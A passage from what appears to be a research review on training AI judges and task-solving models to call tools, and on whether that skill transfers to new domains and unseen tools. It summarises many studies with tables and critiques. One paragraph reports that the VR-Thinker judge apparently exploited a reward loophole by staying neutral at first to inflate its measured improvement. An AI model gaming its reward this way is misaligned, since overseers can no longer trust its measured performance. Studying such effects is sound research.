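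The inference doesn't follow, because an average doesn't show which items received the calls. A judge could average 1.12 calls per item by making one call on every item and a second on 12% of them, which gives a selectivity of zero. It could also reach that average by making two calls on 56% of items and none on the rest, with a selectivity anywhere from −1 to 1. The fixed bonus, which the researchers say led to overuse, produced only about three more calls per hundred items.

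The reward could also explain the plateau. R_succ is a bonus for having at least one successful call, and additional calls don't increase it. Once nearly every attempt includes a call, the rate would therefore settle a little above one, even if the judge ignored need completely.

A better check is to compare call rates on different kinds of item. *LocalAgent* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for a model that decides whether two photographs show the same physical object. The model is a verifier, although it doesn't judge another model's answers. It can send a suspicious region of each photograph to two matching tools, one for appearance and one for geometry. When comparing pairs, it called a tool on 11.3% of the items its base model had got wrong and 6.8% of those the base model had got right.

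The difference is in the right direction, but roughly two-thirds of the calls still went to pairs that the base model could already judge correctly, because it was right on about 77% of all pairs. The verifier also made no call on 89% of the pairs that the base model got wrong. In Wu and colleagues' terms, this breakdown measures only need, not the tool's utility.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues also tested whether LocalAgent transfers to new domains. They trained it on product photographs and, as a control, trained a second model on the same data without tools. LocalAgent was 3 to 12 points more accurate than the control on landmarks, artworks, birds and wildlife, but slightly less accurate on two sets of products. Its average lead over all six sets was 4.9 points. LocalAgent called a tool on only 12% of items. For those calls to explain the whole lead, about 40% of them would have had to correct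 a wrong verdict, and none could have made a correct verdict wrong.

### VR-Thinker and unfamiliar videos

VR-Thinker (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a reward model that compares two AI-generated videos made from the same prompt. It was built from the same base model as ARM-Thinker. It starts with four frames from each video and can use its only tool to retrieve more before giving its verdict.

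VR-Thinker's reward is closer to the ideal rule than ARM-Thinker's. VR-Thinker writes a provisional verdict before each request for frames. Part of its reward is 0.2 times the change in accuracy between the first provisional verdict and the final one, so the judge is rewarded when further evidence corrects a mistake and penalized when it causes one. It also gets a bonus for using the tool, but only if fewer than 20% of the attempts at a prompt use it, which means exactly one of the eight attempts made per prompt.

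When Wang and colleagues gave the first of these rewards more weight, accuracy did not improve further. They suspect that the judge exploited a loophole in the reward by staying neutral at first, which left room for a larger improvement later.

Wang and colleagues tested VR-Thinker on two benchmarks from outside its training data, GenAI-Bench and VideoGen-RewardBench. The second has a name similar to that of the main training set, but its videos come from different generators. Excluding ties, VR-Thinker scored 82.3% and 80.5%, compared with 80.4% and 79.1% for UnifiedReward-Think, a judge of the same size that reasons only in text. On a third benchmark, MJ-Bench-Video, removing the related training data lowered VR-Thinker's score only from 75.6% to 75.1%.

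These results show that the judge works on new prompts and new video generators, but the tool and the task of comparing two generated videos were the same as in training. Wang and colleagues report no run with the tool disabled, so its contribution is unknown, though other results suggest that it helped. Accuracy clearly fell when they ignored the judge's requests and returned random frames from the same videos, so the choice of frames must have mattered, not just the number.

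VR-Thinker's lead over UnifiedReward-Think grew from 1.9 points to 5.0 on the longest 10% of GenAI-Bench videos, where the first eight frames leave out the most. Giving UnifiedReward-Think 32 frames at the start raised its score on the whole benchmark only to 81.0%, and with 256 frames its score fell to 79.8%.

Wang and colleagues also report "overly cautious" reasoning on unfamiliar or ambiguous cases, where the judge requests more frames even though the right verdict is already apparent. This tends to happen when two videos are nearly identical or when one lacks something the prompt asked for. They say it rarely affects accuracy but makes the judge slower, and they give no figures for how often it happens.

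In their example, the prompt asked for a girl walking forward, and the second video showed only an empty street. The judge reasoned that the girl might appear in other frames, so it requested eight more. She did not appear, and the judge still preferred the first video overall. Wang and colleagues count the request as unnecessary, which is a little harsh, because the judge had given its provisional verdict the lowest confidence level. After seeing the new frames, it also changed its rating of motion quality from a tie to a win for the first video.

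## Task-solving models moved to new domains

Most experiments on domain transfer use task-solving models, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges. A task-solving model has to produce an answer, so its need for a calculator is obvious when it can't do a sum. A judge starts from an existing answer, and if that answer is wrong but reads well, the judge may not detect that it needs checking.

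Solvers and judges also differ in how much reward they gain from calling a tool. On a hard arithmetic problem, a solver that guesses gets almost no reward, while a judge that guesses between two answers gets half the maximum on average. A calculation that always settles the question therefore raises the solver's expected reward about twice as much as the judge's, so training reinforces the tool call more strongly in the solver.

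Reward models and task-solving models make the same four decisions about tools. Writing a working program and reading its output are much the same job for both, but the decision whether to call a tool is most likely to differ.

### Python learned on mathematics alone

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained task-solving models to use a Python interpreter on mathematics problems only, then tested them on other subjects. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and relied on reinforcement learning, without example transcripts. The reward for each attempt is:

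R = R_outcome + R_format

R_outcome is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. R_format is 1 for a valid tool call, 0 for one with minor faults and −1 for an invalid one. The model also submits its final answer through a tool, so it can apparently earn the full format reward without running Python. If so, a Python call raises the expected reward only when it makes a correct answer more likely, which is the ideal rule when calls carry no penalty.

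The method, called TGRL, also uses a fixed prompt layout that separates reasoning, tool calls and results. Chen and colleagues compared it with the untrained models and with four earlier methods that train models to use Python for mathematics.

Three of the tests include material outside competition mathematics. GPQA has graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology. TheoremQA has questions that require applying theorems from mathematics and the sciences. WebInstruct covers many subjects, including business and philosophy. The last column averages the scores on four mathematics tests.

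| Model | GPQA | TheoremQA | WebInstruct | Mathematics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained 7B, no tool | 32.4% | 41.4% | 60.4% | 14.1% |
| Untrained 7B with Python | 28.5% | 35.2% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
| ZeroTIR-7B | 34.2% | 46.8% | 65.7% | 41.8% |
| ToRL-7B | 35.8% | 48.6% | 68.2% | 44.2% |
| SimpleTIR-7B | 36.2% | 49.5% | 70.7% | 49.9% |
| TGRL-7B | 35.6% | 50.3% | 73.6% | 51.1% |
| Untrained 32B, no tool | 38.6% | 48.2% | 68.5% | 12.3% |
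| Untrained 32B with Python | 35.1% | 42.8% | 61.9% | 13.6% |
| ReTool-32B | 42.3% | 54.7% | 76.8% | 61.4% |
| SimpleTIR-32B | 43.5% | 56.3% | 78.1% | 59.2% |
| TGRL-32B | 46.4% | 57.4% | 82.3% | 65.3% |

Every model trained on mathematics beat the untrained model of its size on all three broader tests. TGRL's average lead over SimpleTIR on those tests is only 1.1 points at 7B and 2.7 at 32B, so most of the improvement over the untrained models doesn't depend on TGRL's special design.

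The 7B model's gains shrink as the questions get further from mathematics. TGRL added 37 points on the mathematics tests, 13 on WebInstruct, 9 on TheoremQA and 3 on GPQA. WebInstruct and TheoremQA also include some mathematics. The version of GPQA used here has 198 questions, so 3 points is about six questions. The 32B model's gain on GPQA was more convincing, at 7.8 points.

Some of the improvement may come from learning how to present an answer. The untrained 32B model scored 43.1% on MATH-500, one of the mathematics tests, while the 7B model scored 51.9%, even though the 32B model did better on all three broader tests. The scoring program probably failed to recognise some correct answers. Training rewarded the required format, and using that format would help in every subject.

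Giving the untrained 7B model access to Python lowered its MATH-500 score from 51.9% to 18.0%. The model's poor programs may not fully explain the drop. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues observed in *A Full-Pipeline Recipe for Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that enabling tools can lower the scores of strong reasoning models even when they make almost no calls.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without the two-part reward, the 7B model still reached 37.5% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 3.2% before training. But it scored 60.2% on WebInstruct, about the same as the untrained model's 60.4%. The 32B model also improved greatly on the AIME but gained only 0.4 points on WebInstruct. A model can evidently learn to solve mathematics problems with Python without improving in other domains.

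### Were the calls in other subjects useful?

Chen and colleagues measured how much the 7B model interacted with its tools in five WebInstruct subjects: mathematics, physics, business, philosophy and biology. After training, the model took more turns and wrote less text in each subject, and its accuracy rose. They conclude that a pattern of tool use, independent of subject knowledge, transferred from mathematics.

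The turn counts, published only as a chart, show that tool calling carried over to other subjects. They don't show whether the calls were made on the questions where Python helped. The counts may also include the final call that submits the answer, so the number of Python calls is uncertain.

Chen and colleagues report 80.8% on philosophy, apparently for the 32B model. This matches the biology score and is slightly higher than the 79.2% on business. Few philosophy questions need a program, so if accuracy rose there as much as in physics, better reasoning or formatting is a more plausible explanation than better tool use.

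Chen and colleagues don't report results for the trained model with Python disabled, or for a control model trained without Python like the one for TIR-Judge. The gains in new subjects therefore can't be attributed to the Python calls.

One of the paper's transcripts shows how a sensible call can still go wrong in a new subject. The model had to find the pressure of nitric oxide in a gas mixture at equilibrium. It used Python to work out which way the reaction would go, solve a cubic equation, and put the solution back into the formula. The last step returned 0.060, the equilibrium constant in the question, and the model answered 37.2 torr.

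All three programs used pressures in torr, but an equilibrium constant stated without units is normally based on pressures in atmospheres or bar. With those units, the reaction goes the other way, and the pressure rises from 43 torr to about 265. The final check also used torr, so it couldn't catch the mistake. A judge that reran the programs to check the answer would approve it for the same reason.

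### One visual domain at a time

*OpenVisTool* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares training on a single domain with training on a mixture, as Xu and colleagues did for TIR-Judge, and publishes the numbers. Its task-solving models work with images in five domains: answering questions about charts, about tables and about small details in photographs, clicking on a named item in a screenshot, and writing the code for a web page from a picture of it. All five domains share one set of tools, which includes cropping, drawing lines, isolating a colour and running code.

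Xiang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on 42,048 transcripts from a stronger model. To select these transcripts, they first chose questions that Qwen3.5-9B answered correctly in at most two of four tries without tools. They then kept a transcript only if its answer was right and showing Qwen3.5-9B the tool calls and results raised its success rate by at least 25 percentage points. This increase directly estimates p₁ − p₀, the gain in the ideal rule, for each training example.

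The filter removes useless calls, but every remaining transcript contains at least one call, and the average is seven. The data therefore contains no examples of questions best answered without tools. Xiang and colleagues describe the data as teaching when and how to seek visual evidence, but models can learn from it when to seek evidence only within tasks that already need tools.

The table shows scores for Qwen3.5-9B on their benchmark. The first row is for the untrained model without tools, and all the other rows are for models with tools.

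| Training | Charts | Screenshots | Tables | Photographs | Web pages | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, no tools | 34.6 | 27.1 | 29.0 | 35.6 | 40.1 | 33.3 |
| None | 28.4 | 24.8 | 26.8 | 38.7 | 42.0 | 32.1 |
| Charts only | 46.6 | 22.2 | 37.1 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 37.4 |
| Screenshots only | 41.4 | 36.3 | 38.7 | 52.8 | 39.1 | 41.7 |
| Tables only | 45.7 | 20.5 | 38.9 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
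| Photographs only | 45.7 | 23.3 | 40.9 | 57.3 | 21.6 | 37.8 |
| Web pages only | 41.6 | 18.2 | 38.5 | 42.2 | 44.6 | 37.0 |
| All five | 49.3 | 31.6 | 43.1 | 59.4 | 45.5 | 45.8 |

Training on another domain always improved scores on charts, tables and photographs, by 3.5 to 17.3 points over the untrained model with tools, and always lowered them on screenshots and web pages. Tasks in the first three domains require a short answer to a question about an image. Screenshot tasks require a click in exactly the right place, and web page tasks require a complete page of code, so a habit learned in another domain is more likely to interfere.

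The largest loss came from training on photographs, which lowered the web page score from 42.0 to 21.6. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to a clash of strategies, because repeatedly zooming in on small regions helps with finding details but not with reading the layout of a whole page. The losses on screenshots are less certain because they amount to only 1.5 to 6.6 points on 117 items, or about two to eight clicks.

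Training on screenshots improved performance in the other domains by an average of 9 points, compared with 2 to 5 points for training on any other single domain. This may be because screenshots contain a lot of detail. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* found that performance in new domains correlates strongly with how much information the training environment gives an agent to process and how much planning it requires. However, its agents were trained by reinforcement learning, a different method from the one used here.

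The full mixture did best in every domain except screenshots. Xiang and colleagues conclude that it taught the model to match its strategy to the image. But as with TIR-Judge's mixture, no run leaves just one domain out, so the model may have learned a separate habit for each. The training sets also differ greatly in size, and the photograph set has 1,941 transcripts, less than a twentieth of the mixture.

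### Separating the tools from the training

As a control, Xiang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on new transcripts written for the same questions but without tool calls, using the same training budget. This model did worse than all three versions trained on tool transcripts, including those that used only one of the two filters. Practice on hard questions therefore doesn't explain the whole improvement.

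The control used the full mixture, so it doesn't show how much tools contributed when a model moved from one domain to another. Some of that transfer could come from better reasoning. After training on the full mixture, Qwen3.5-9B also improved with its tools switched off, from 61.2% to 66.9% on a chart benchmark and from 82.1% to 88.5% on a table benchmark.

A second experiment comes closer to showing that tool calls caused a gain on unfamiliar tests. Xiang and colleagues ran the trained model on two outside benchmarks, Agentic-MME and VTC-Bench, and recorded its tool calls and their results. They then gave these records to the original, untrained Qwen3.5-9B, without the trained model's reasoning or final answers.

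| Qwen3.5-9B | Agentic-MME | VTC-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained, no tools | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| Untrained, given the trained model's calls and results | 37.7 | 38.1 |
| Trained, with tools | 41.6 | 41.4 |

The recorded calls alone gave the untrained model 5 of the 8.9 points gained on Agentic-MME and 8 of the 11.3 on VTC-Bench, so the trained model had apparently gathered useful evidence on tests it had not trained for. The split is only approximate because a call can contain part of the model's reasoning, such as a program that computes the final answer.

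None of these results measure whether a model calls tools selectively. For their own benchmark, the researchers kept only chart and table questions on which tools had raised the score of at least one strong model by about 40 points or more. This left 110 of 2,162 chart questions and 126 of 5,522 table questions, so a model that always calls a tool loses little on the benchmark.

### AgentRM: scoring and acting

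*AgentRM* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning a model that takes actions to fine-tuning a reward model that scores those actions. The reward model calls no tools. Xu and colleagues compare TIR-Judge with a different system, also called AgentRM, by Peng and colleagues.

The three training tasks take place in text. In WebShop the agent buys a product online, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in SciWorld it carries out science experiments. To train the reward model, an agent explores each task many times, trying several actions at each step. The value V(s) of a situation s is the average final reward of the attempts that continue from it. The reward model's estimate, V̂(s), is trained to minimise the average squared error:

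L = (1/N) × Σ (V̂(s) − V(s))²

N is the number of situations. In use, the acting model makes five attempts at a task and the reward model picks one. The table shows how many points the score changed after fine-tuning either model on a single task.

| Fine-tuned model and task | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acting model, WebShop | +3.57 | −34.32 | −44.44 |
| Acting model, ALFWorld | −8.41 | +36.53 | −33.18 |
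| Acting model, SciWorld | −42.73 | −35.07 | +20.87 |
| Reward model, WebShop | +9.04 | +5.73 | +16.34 |
| Reward model, ALFWorld | −2.14 | +6.98 | −0.11 |
| Reward model, SciWorld | +0.04 | +4.81 | +14.43 |

Fine-tuning the acting model on one task always lowered its scores on the other two, by an average of 33 points. Fine-tuning the reward model on one task raised scores on the others by an average of 4 points, and the largest drop was 2 points. Xia and colleagues suggest that an acting model learns to repeat action sequences it has seen, while a reward model learns to judge how promising a situation is, which depends less on exact wording.

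Another experiment supports the first half of this explanation. Xia and colleagues changed the ALFWorld command "clean (object) with (place)" to "clean (object) using (place)", along with the matching commands for heating and cooling. The success rate of AgentGym, an agent trained on ALFWorld, fell from 61.9% to 29.1%. An acting model without this training, guided by the reward model, stayed at 54.5%. Much of that stability may come from the acting model, which had not learned to rely on the original wording.

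The design of the comparison also favours the reward model. An acting model that issues the wrong commands can fail completely, but a reward model only chooses among five attempts by a working agent, so even choosing at random would leave the expected score roughly unchanged. Three of the reward model's six transfer results are gains of 4.81 to 16.34 points, which show transfer. The other three are close to zero, so they are no evidence that it had learned anything useful for the other task.

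A reward model trained on all three tasks also helped on five of six unfamiliar tasks. The success rate in text mazes rose from 52% to 80%, and the score on a test where the agent looks up information with tools rose from 76.1 to 82.1. The score on planning puzzles fell from 37.7 to 33.3.

The same reward model made almost no difference when the agent solved mathematics problems with Python. The score fell from 81.1% to 79.1% on one benchmark and rose from 48.4% to 49.2% on another. The simpler explanation is that the reward model's choices were no better than chance on these problems, although Xia and colleagues take the results as a sign that it had acquired general reasoning abilities.

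### A judge does both jobs

A tool-calling judge uses one network both to call tools and to score answers. When it writes a program or a search query, it produces a sequence of actions, and training makes the sequences that worked more likely. Its score is closer to what AgentRM produces. Themis's training loss has separate terms for the tool calls and the score.

Such a judge could follow the pattern of AgentRM's reward model in a new domain if it still read answers well and its poor tool calls did little damage. That is plausible because a judge can ignore a useless result and still give a verdict, as Themis did when its empty search returned a dictionary entry for "none". An agent, by contrast, makes no progress when it sends a command the game doesn't recognise.

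A judge would show the same pattern as the acting model if it kept writing the programs it had learned to write and believed whatever they returned. TIR-Judge did this when its faulty search pattern found no list items in an answer that had seven. It also transferred poorly after training on a single domain, which looks more like the acting model's pattern, although the cause may have been its verdicts rather than its tool calls.

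Xiang and colleagues' replay experiment could distinguish these possibilities. An experimenter would record a trained judge's tool calls and their results in a new domain, then give them to an untrained judge. If the untrained judge's verdicts improved, the calls themselves would have transferred to the new domain.

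## Task-solving models given new tools or changed interfaces

Papers on task-solving models use the phrase "unseen tools" for three different tests. The easiest is an interface change, such as a new name for a familiar function. A harder test gives the model a new function of a familiar kind, such as a route planner for a model that already works with maps. In the hardest, the whole tool set is new, so a model that learned with a search engine might have to use a hospital's records system. Success with renamed functions shows that a model reads tool descriptions, but not that it can use a new tool.

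The TGRL models used the same Python interpreter when they moved from mathematics to other subjects, so they were not tested with new tools or changed interfaces. ARM-Thinker's reinforcement learning did not include the instruction checkers, but the model had already been trained with them.

### Random names for familiar tools

*AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to cope with interface changes. The model had seven tools, including one that returns an object's coordinates, one that draws a path on a map, and one that pastes a puzzle piece into an image.

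During training, the researchers replaced tool and argument names with random strings, so "GetWeather" might become "Func_X7a2". They also had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase the descriptions. The trained model could no longer link a fixed name to a type of question, so it had to read the description.

To test this, they used only jigsaw puzzles for supervised fine-tuning, then ran reinforcement learning on jigsaws, map tasks and questions about web pages. In the map tasks, the model either finds a safe route across a frozen lake or decides whether a given route is safe. For the evaluation, they gave every tool a completely different definition but kept its function the same. The table shows accuracy for each combination of fixed and randomized definitions. The last column covers only the part of WebMMU about actions on a page.

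| Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning | Maps (VSP) | Jigsaws | Web pages (GUIChat) | Web pages (WebMMU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 28.1% | 45.7% | 68.1% | 67.5% |
| Fixed | None | 29.4% | 83.5% | 36.6% | 41.9% |
| Randomized | None | 30.4% | 77.9% | 35.6% | 42.9% |
| None | Fixed | 30.7% | 66.1% | 82.5% | 67.7% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 28.0% | 59.2% | 80.4% | 59.8% |
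| Randomized | Fixed | 47.3% | 90.6% | 82.7% | 69.1% |
| Randomized | Randomized | 78.9% | 83.5% | 80.9% | 70.9% |

With fixed definitions in both stages, the model did no better on maps than before training. It judged 49.8% of the given routes correctly, about the same as guessing, and found a safe route on only 9.8% of maps. With randomized definitions in both stages, those figures were 95.2% and 65.3%.

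Better reasoning without tools is unlikely to explain most of this gain. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained the same base model on the map tasks without tools, and it reached 30.2% with reinforcement learning and 46.6% with supervised fine-tuning, well below 78.9%.

The model practised the map tasks during reinforcement learning. Song and colleagues call these tasks unseen, but they left them out of only the supervised stage. The result is therefore about interface changes rather than domain transfer.

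Randomization made almost no difference on GUIChat. Extending it from the supervised stage to reinforcement learning raised the map score by 32 points but lowered the jigsaw score by 7.

The table also lacks scores for the same models with their original tool definitions, so it is hard to tell whether the model trained with fixed definitions couldn't call renamed tools or never learned the map tasks properly. One comparison suggests that the changed interface was the problem. A model trained only on maps, by reinforcement learning with fixed definitions, scored 73.2%, apparently with the original definitions at test time. The equivalent model in the table scored 30.7% with changed definitions, though it had also trained on three tasks instead of one.

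DeepEyes, which was trained to zoom in on images, scored 90.1% on V* with its own tool definitions but 67.5% in the new setup, where it made only about two tool calls per hundred questions. The new setup also changed the types of tool and the order of the image and question, so the new names may not be the only cause of the drop. AdaReasoner's final version made 147 calls per hundred questions but scored 70.7%, still far below DeepEyes with familiar definitions.

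### A route planner added at test time

In a second experiment in *AdaReasoner*, the researchers withheld a route planner from two models during training, then offered it to them during evaluation. The tool computes the shortest safe route between two points. One of the two models had also trained on examples of backtracking after a mistake. A third model had access to the route planner during reinforcement learning.

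| Backtracking examples | Route planner | Finding a route | Checking a route | Planner calls that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | Unavailable | 44.8% | 94.2% | – |
| No | New at test time | 62.3% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Yes | Unavailable | 84.3% | 99.8% | – |
| Yes | New at test time | 55.2% | 84.6% | 16.9% |
| No | Available in reinforcement learning | 96.3% | 99.2% | 100% |

The model without backtracking examples learned to call the planner from its description alone, and the model's route-finding accuracy rose by 17.5 points. This is tool transfer, although the planner used the same calling format and kind of map coordinates as the familiar tools.

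However, the model also used the planner when checking routes, where it doesn't help because knowing the shortest route doesn't show whether a different route is safe. Accuracy on these checks fell by 14.2 points, and the overall score rose by only 3 points. The model's ability to make valid calls transferred, but not its ability to decide when a call was worthwhile.

The stronger model did much worse. Most of its planner calls failed, and its score on route finding, a task it had already handled well, fell 29 points. Adding a useful tool can therefore lower the performance of a model that has a good strategy without it.

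Reinforcement learning with the planner fixed both problems. The model came to use it about once per map when finding routes, while its use for checking fell towards zero. Song and colleagues conclude that a model's use of new tools is unstable until reinforcement learning includes them. It is sensible for developers to include them, but the tools are then no longer unseen.

### More kinds of tool in training

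In *DIVE*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 373 tools for general use, finance, biology, medicine and academic research. Each task offers between 15 and 50 of them, so the model has to choose from a different list each time.

To create each task, the researchers had a strong model run real tools, collect the results, and then write a question whose answer followed from them. This guarantees that the question can be answered with the tools and provides a known answer to check against during training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 48,000 successful transcripts, then with reinforcement learning on 3,200 tasks.

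Its score rose by an average of 22.2 points across nine outside benchmarks. The average gain was about 27 points on the five that mainly use search and browsing, which the training tools already covered, and about 16 points on the four with unfamiliar tools. The table gives success rates on those four and includes WebExplorer-8B, a model trained specifically for web research, for comparison.

| Benchmark | Tools | Untrained | WebExplorer-8B | DIVE, supervised only | DIVE, full training |
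| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent Benchmark | Company filings and web search | 2.0% | 4.0% | 28.0% | 34.0% |
| MedAgentBench | Medical records system | 38.4% | 17.8% | 50.2% | 57.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Command line and code editor | 10.8% | 7.0% | 13.2% | 18.3% |
| Toolathlon | 604 tools from 32 apps | 0.9% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |

The finance benchmark accounts for about half of the total gain on these four. Its tools are new, but finance was one of the training domains. The gains on SWE-bench Verified and Toolathlon are better evidence of transfer to wholly new tool sets, and they are much smaller. None of the runs disabled the tools, but a model can't edit a codebase or update a patient's record without them, so much of this success required tool calls.

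WebExplorer-8B shows the danger of narrow training. Its score on MedAgentBench was less than half that of the untrained model.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested whether variety matters more than the amount of data. They trained one model on 12,000 examples from four domains and another on 48,000 research tasks that used only search and browsing. The model trained on the smaller, more varied set did better across the benchmarks. When both sets had 48,000 examples, the model trained on varied data averaged 32.2 after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 22.5 for the model trained on narrow data.

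These experiments changed the subjects and types of task along with the tools, so the tools may not explain all of the gains. Another comparison helps a little to separate these effects. Starting from finance, the researchers added either new combinations of the same finance tools or tools from other domains. The gains from new combinations eventually levelled off, while adding new domains kept improving the results. Exposure to new functions seems to matter more than seeing familiar ones in new combinations.

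### Distractors and altered outputs

Real tool lists contain near-duplicates, and real tools return messy results. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, built both problems into training. They started with simple examples containing one tool and one correct call, then added tools that looked relevant but didn't help, reworded the requests, buried results in long system logs, or changed the format of the results. The correct call and answer stayed the same, so a program could still compute the reward. A small language model graded responses to other examples, which contained failed tools or requests that no tool could satisfy.

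The training and test tools did not overlap in subject or definition. On BFCL v3, a benchmark for calling functions from their descriptions, Qwen2.5-14B's score rose from 56.5% to 59.9%. On ACEBench, which tests similar skills, it rose from 53.0% to 59.3%. The 7B model gained 3.1 points on BFCL v3 and 8.6 points on ACEBench.

The 14B model improved most clearly at declining to call a function when none fitted the request, from 69.3% to 81.2%. Its score for making a call when a function did fit fell from 83.3% to 72.2%. Those two percentages match a test of only 18 items, which would make the drop two items, and that could easily be chance. Scores on long conversations did not improve at either model size.

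One transcript shows the trained 7B model adapting its input to a new tool. A user asked for the weather in Yosemite National Park, at Mariposa, California. The tool's description specified a location such as "San Francisco, CA". The untrained model sent the park's full name and address, while the trained model sent "Mariposa, CA".

It is unclear how much the distractors or altered outputs contributed, because Xu, Li and colleagues report no run that removes either one and no run of reinforcement learning on the simple examples alone. The large improvement in declining calls may come mostly from training on requests that no tool could satisfy, which teaches that skill directly.

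Changing a tool's output while keeping the original answer is also risky. In one published training example, a content-planning tool returned only a maintenance notice, but the recorded answer still announced a 12-week calendar with 36 posts. Rewarding that answer as correct would teach the model to ignore what the tool returned. The same mistake would be especially damaging in a judge's training data.

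### Choosing among unfamiliar functions

*ToolSearcher* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that practice with similar tools helps. Its model searches a large catalogue for the tools a task needs. It trained on StableToolBench, which contains about 16,000 tools. For the first 30% of the data, each search covered only one category, such as sports or finance, so the results looked alike and the model had to read them closely.

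The researchers tested the models on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps with 457 functions. Scores for choosing the right functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.327 to 0.514 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.436 to 0.562 for Qwen3-4B. The single-category searches gave the models practice at telling similar tools apart. Training without them lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score by 0.036 on StableToolBench and by 0.081 on AppWorld, so this practice mattered more when the tools were unfamiliar.

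Better selection also led to more completed tasks. Training raised the success rate from 13.3% to 33.4% with the 7B model's selections and from 15.2% to 37.2% with the 4B model's. These figures are consistent with a test of 105 tasks, so the 7B model's selections led to about 20 more successes. The 7B model's lead over the best rival method was only about six tasks, which could be due to chance.

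The model used a search engine to find tools among AppWorld's 457 functions, and GPT-5-mini wrote the code that called them. AppWorld therefore tests only the choice of tool, one of the four decisions in a tool-calling policy. The model's own tool, the search engine, was the same as in training.

### Does supervised training cause memorized interfaces?

Many researchers argue that supervised fine-tuning makes models memorize call formats, while reinforcement learning teaches them to generalize. A fair test requires training both ways on the same examples, as Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) did with 4,000 examples in *ToolRL*. Their reward compares the tool names, argument names and values in each call with those in a reference call. A perfect match earns 3, a complete mismatch earns −3, and correct formatting adds 1.

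The table shows results on BFCL v3 and on Bamboogle, a set of questions that the models answered with a web search tool. The training examples did not include this kind of open-ended question answering.

| Model | BFCL, untrained | BFCL, supervised | BFCL, reinforcement | Bamboogle, untrained | Bamboogle, supervised | Bamboogle, reinforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% | 40.7% | 46.2% | 20.8% | 23.2% | 44.0% |
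| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% | 42.0% | 53.0% | 52.0% | 49.6% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 36.5% | 58.4% | 69.6% | 30.4% | 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% | 44.2% | 44.1% | 34.4% | 48.8% | 52.0% |

Reinforcement learning clearly outperformed supervised fine-tuning for the Qwen models, but the two methods tied for Llama on BFCL. The largest gap, for Qwen2.5-7B on Bamboogle, arose almost entirely because supervised fine-tuning made the model worse; reinforcement learning improved on the untrained model by only 2.4 points.

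This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memorizing interfaces. Both methods used training data in which a quarter of the examples had randomized tool and argument names. Reinforcement learning also had the model make four new attempts at each example on each of 15 passes through the data, practice that supervised fine-tuning doesn't provide.

*SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) reports the opposite ranking. It compares the methods across several training sets and model sizes, with identical prompt formats. Supervised fine-tuning was the most accurate in 15 settings, reinforcement learning in two, and a combination of the two in one. The winning version of supervised fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. That may protect abilities the model already has, which would help explain why this version avoided the kind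 of damage seen in Qwen2.5-7B.

The content of the supervised examples also matters. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) distinguishes new tools in a familiar format from new tools in a new format. It finds that supervised fine-tuning alone is more likely to tie a model to one format, but that adding examples focused on the reasoning process reduces the harm. *PRIOR* (2026) describes three models that were trained on different supervised examples and then went through the same reinforcement learning. They reached similar training accuracy, but one used tools more often, one used them less, and one almost stopped using them. The last had learned from examples with much less reasoning before each call.

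*AdaReasoner* has the most direct evidence on interfaces, which contradicts the common claim. After supervised fine-tuning with fixed definitions, the model solved 83.5% of jigsaws when the definitions were changed, close to the 84.2% it apparently achieved with the original ones. Reinforcement learning with fixed definitions then lowered its score to 59.2%. When the supervised stage had used random names, the same reinforcement learning raised the score from 77.9% to 90.6%.

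The reward suggests how reinforcement learning could have tied the model to its interface:

R = R_format × (λ_tool × R_tool + λ_acc × R_acc)

R_format is 1 if every step has the right format and 0 otherwise, and R_acc rewards a correct final answer. R_tool gives up to four points for a well-formed call, a valid tool name, correct argument names and suitable values. The λ terms set the weights. If the names never change, a model can earn some of these points by repeating the same strings. But dropping R_tool would hurt accuracy, which in one experiment on maps was 71.5% without it and 93.3% when it had twice the weight of the final answer. Randomizing the names keeps this benefit, and repeating the same strings no longer earns points.

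Results from the other studies also suggest that varied training matters more than the choice of method. Supervised fine-tuning alone produced 16.2 points of DIVE's 22.2-point average gain. Two of the rival reinforcement learning methods in *ToolSearcher* improved Qwen3-4B's tool selection on StableToolBench but worsened it on AppWorld.

A more detailed reward might also help. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that makes no tool calls itself but scores each search or program that another model runs. A call counts as good only if it is necessary and well executed. Adding these scores to reinforcement learning raised average accuracy on search questions by one to two points, and the researchers report that it also helped models adapt to unseen tools.

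### Applying these methods to judges

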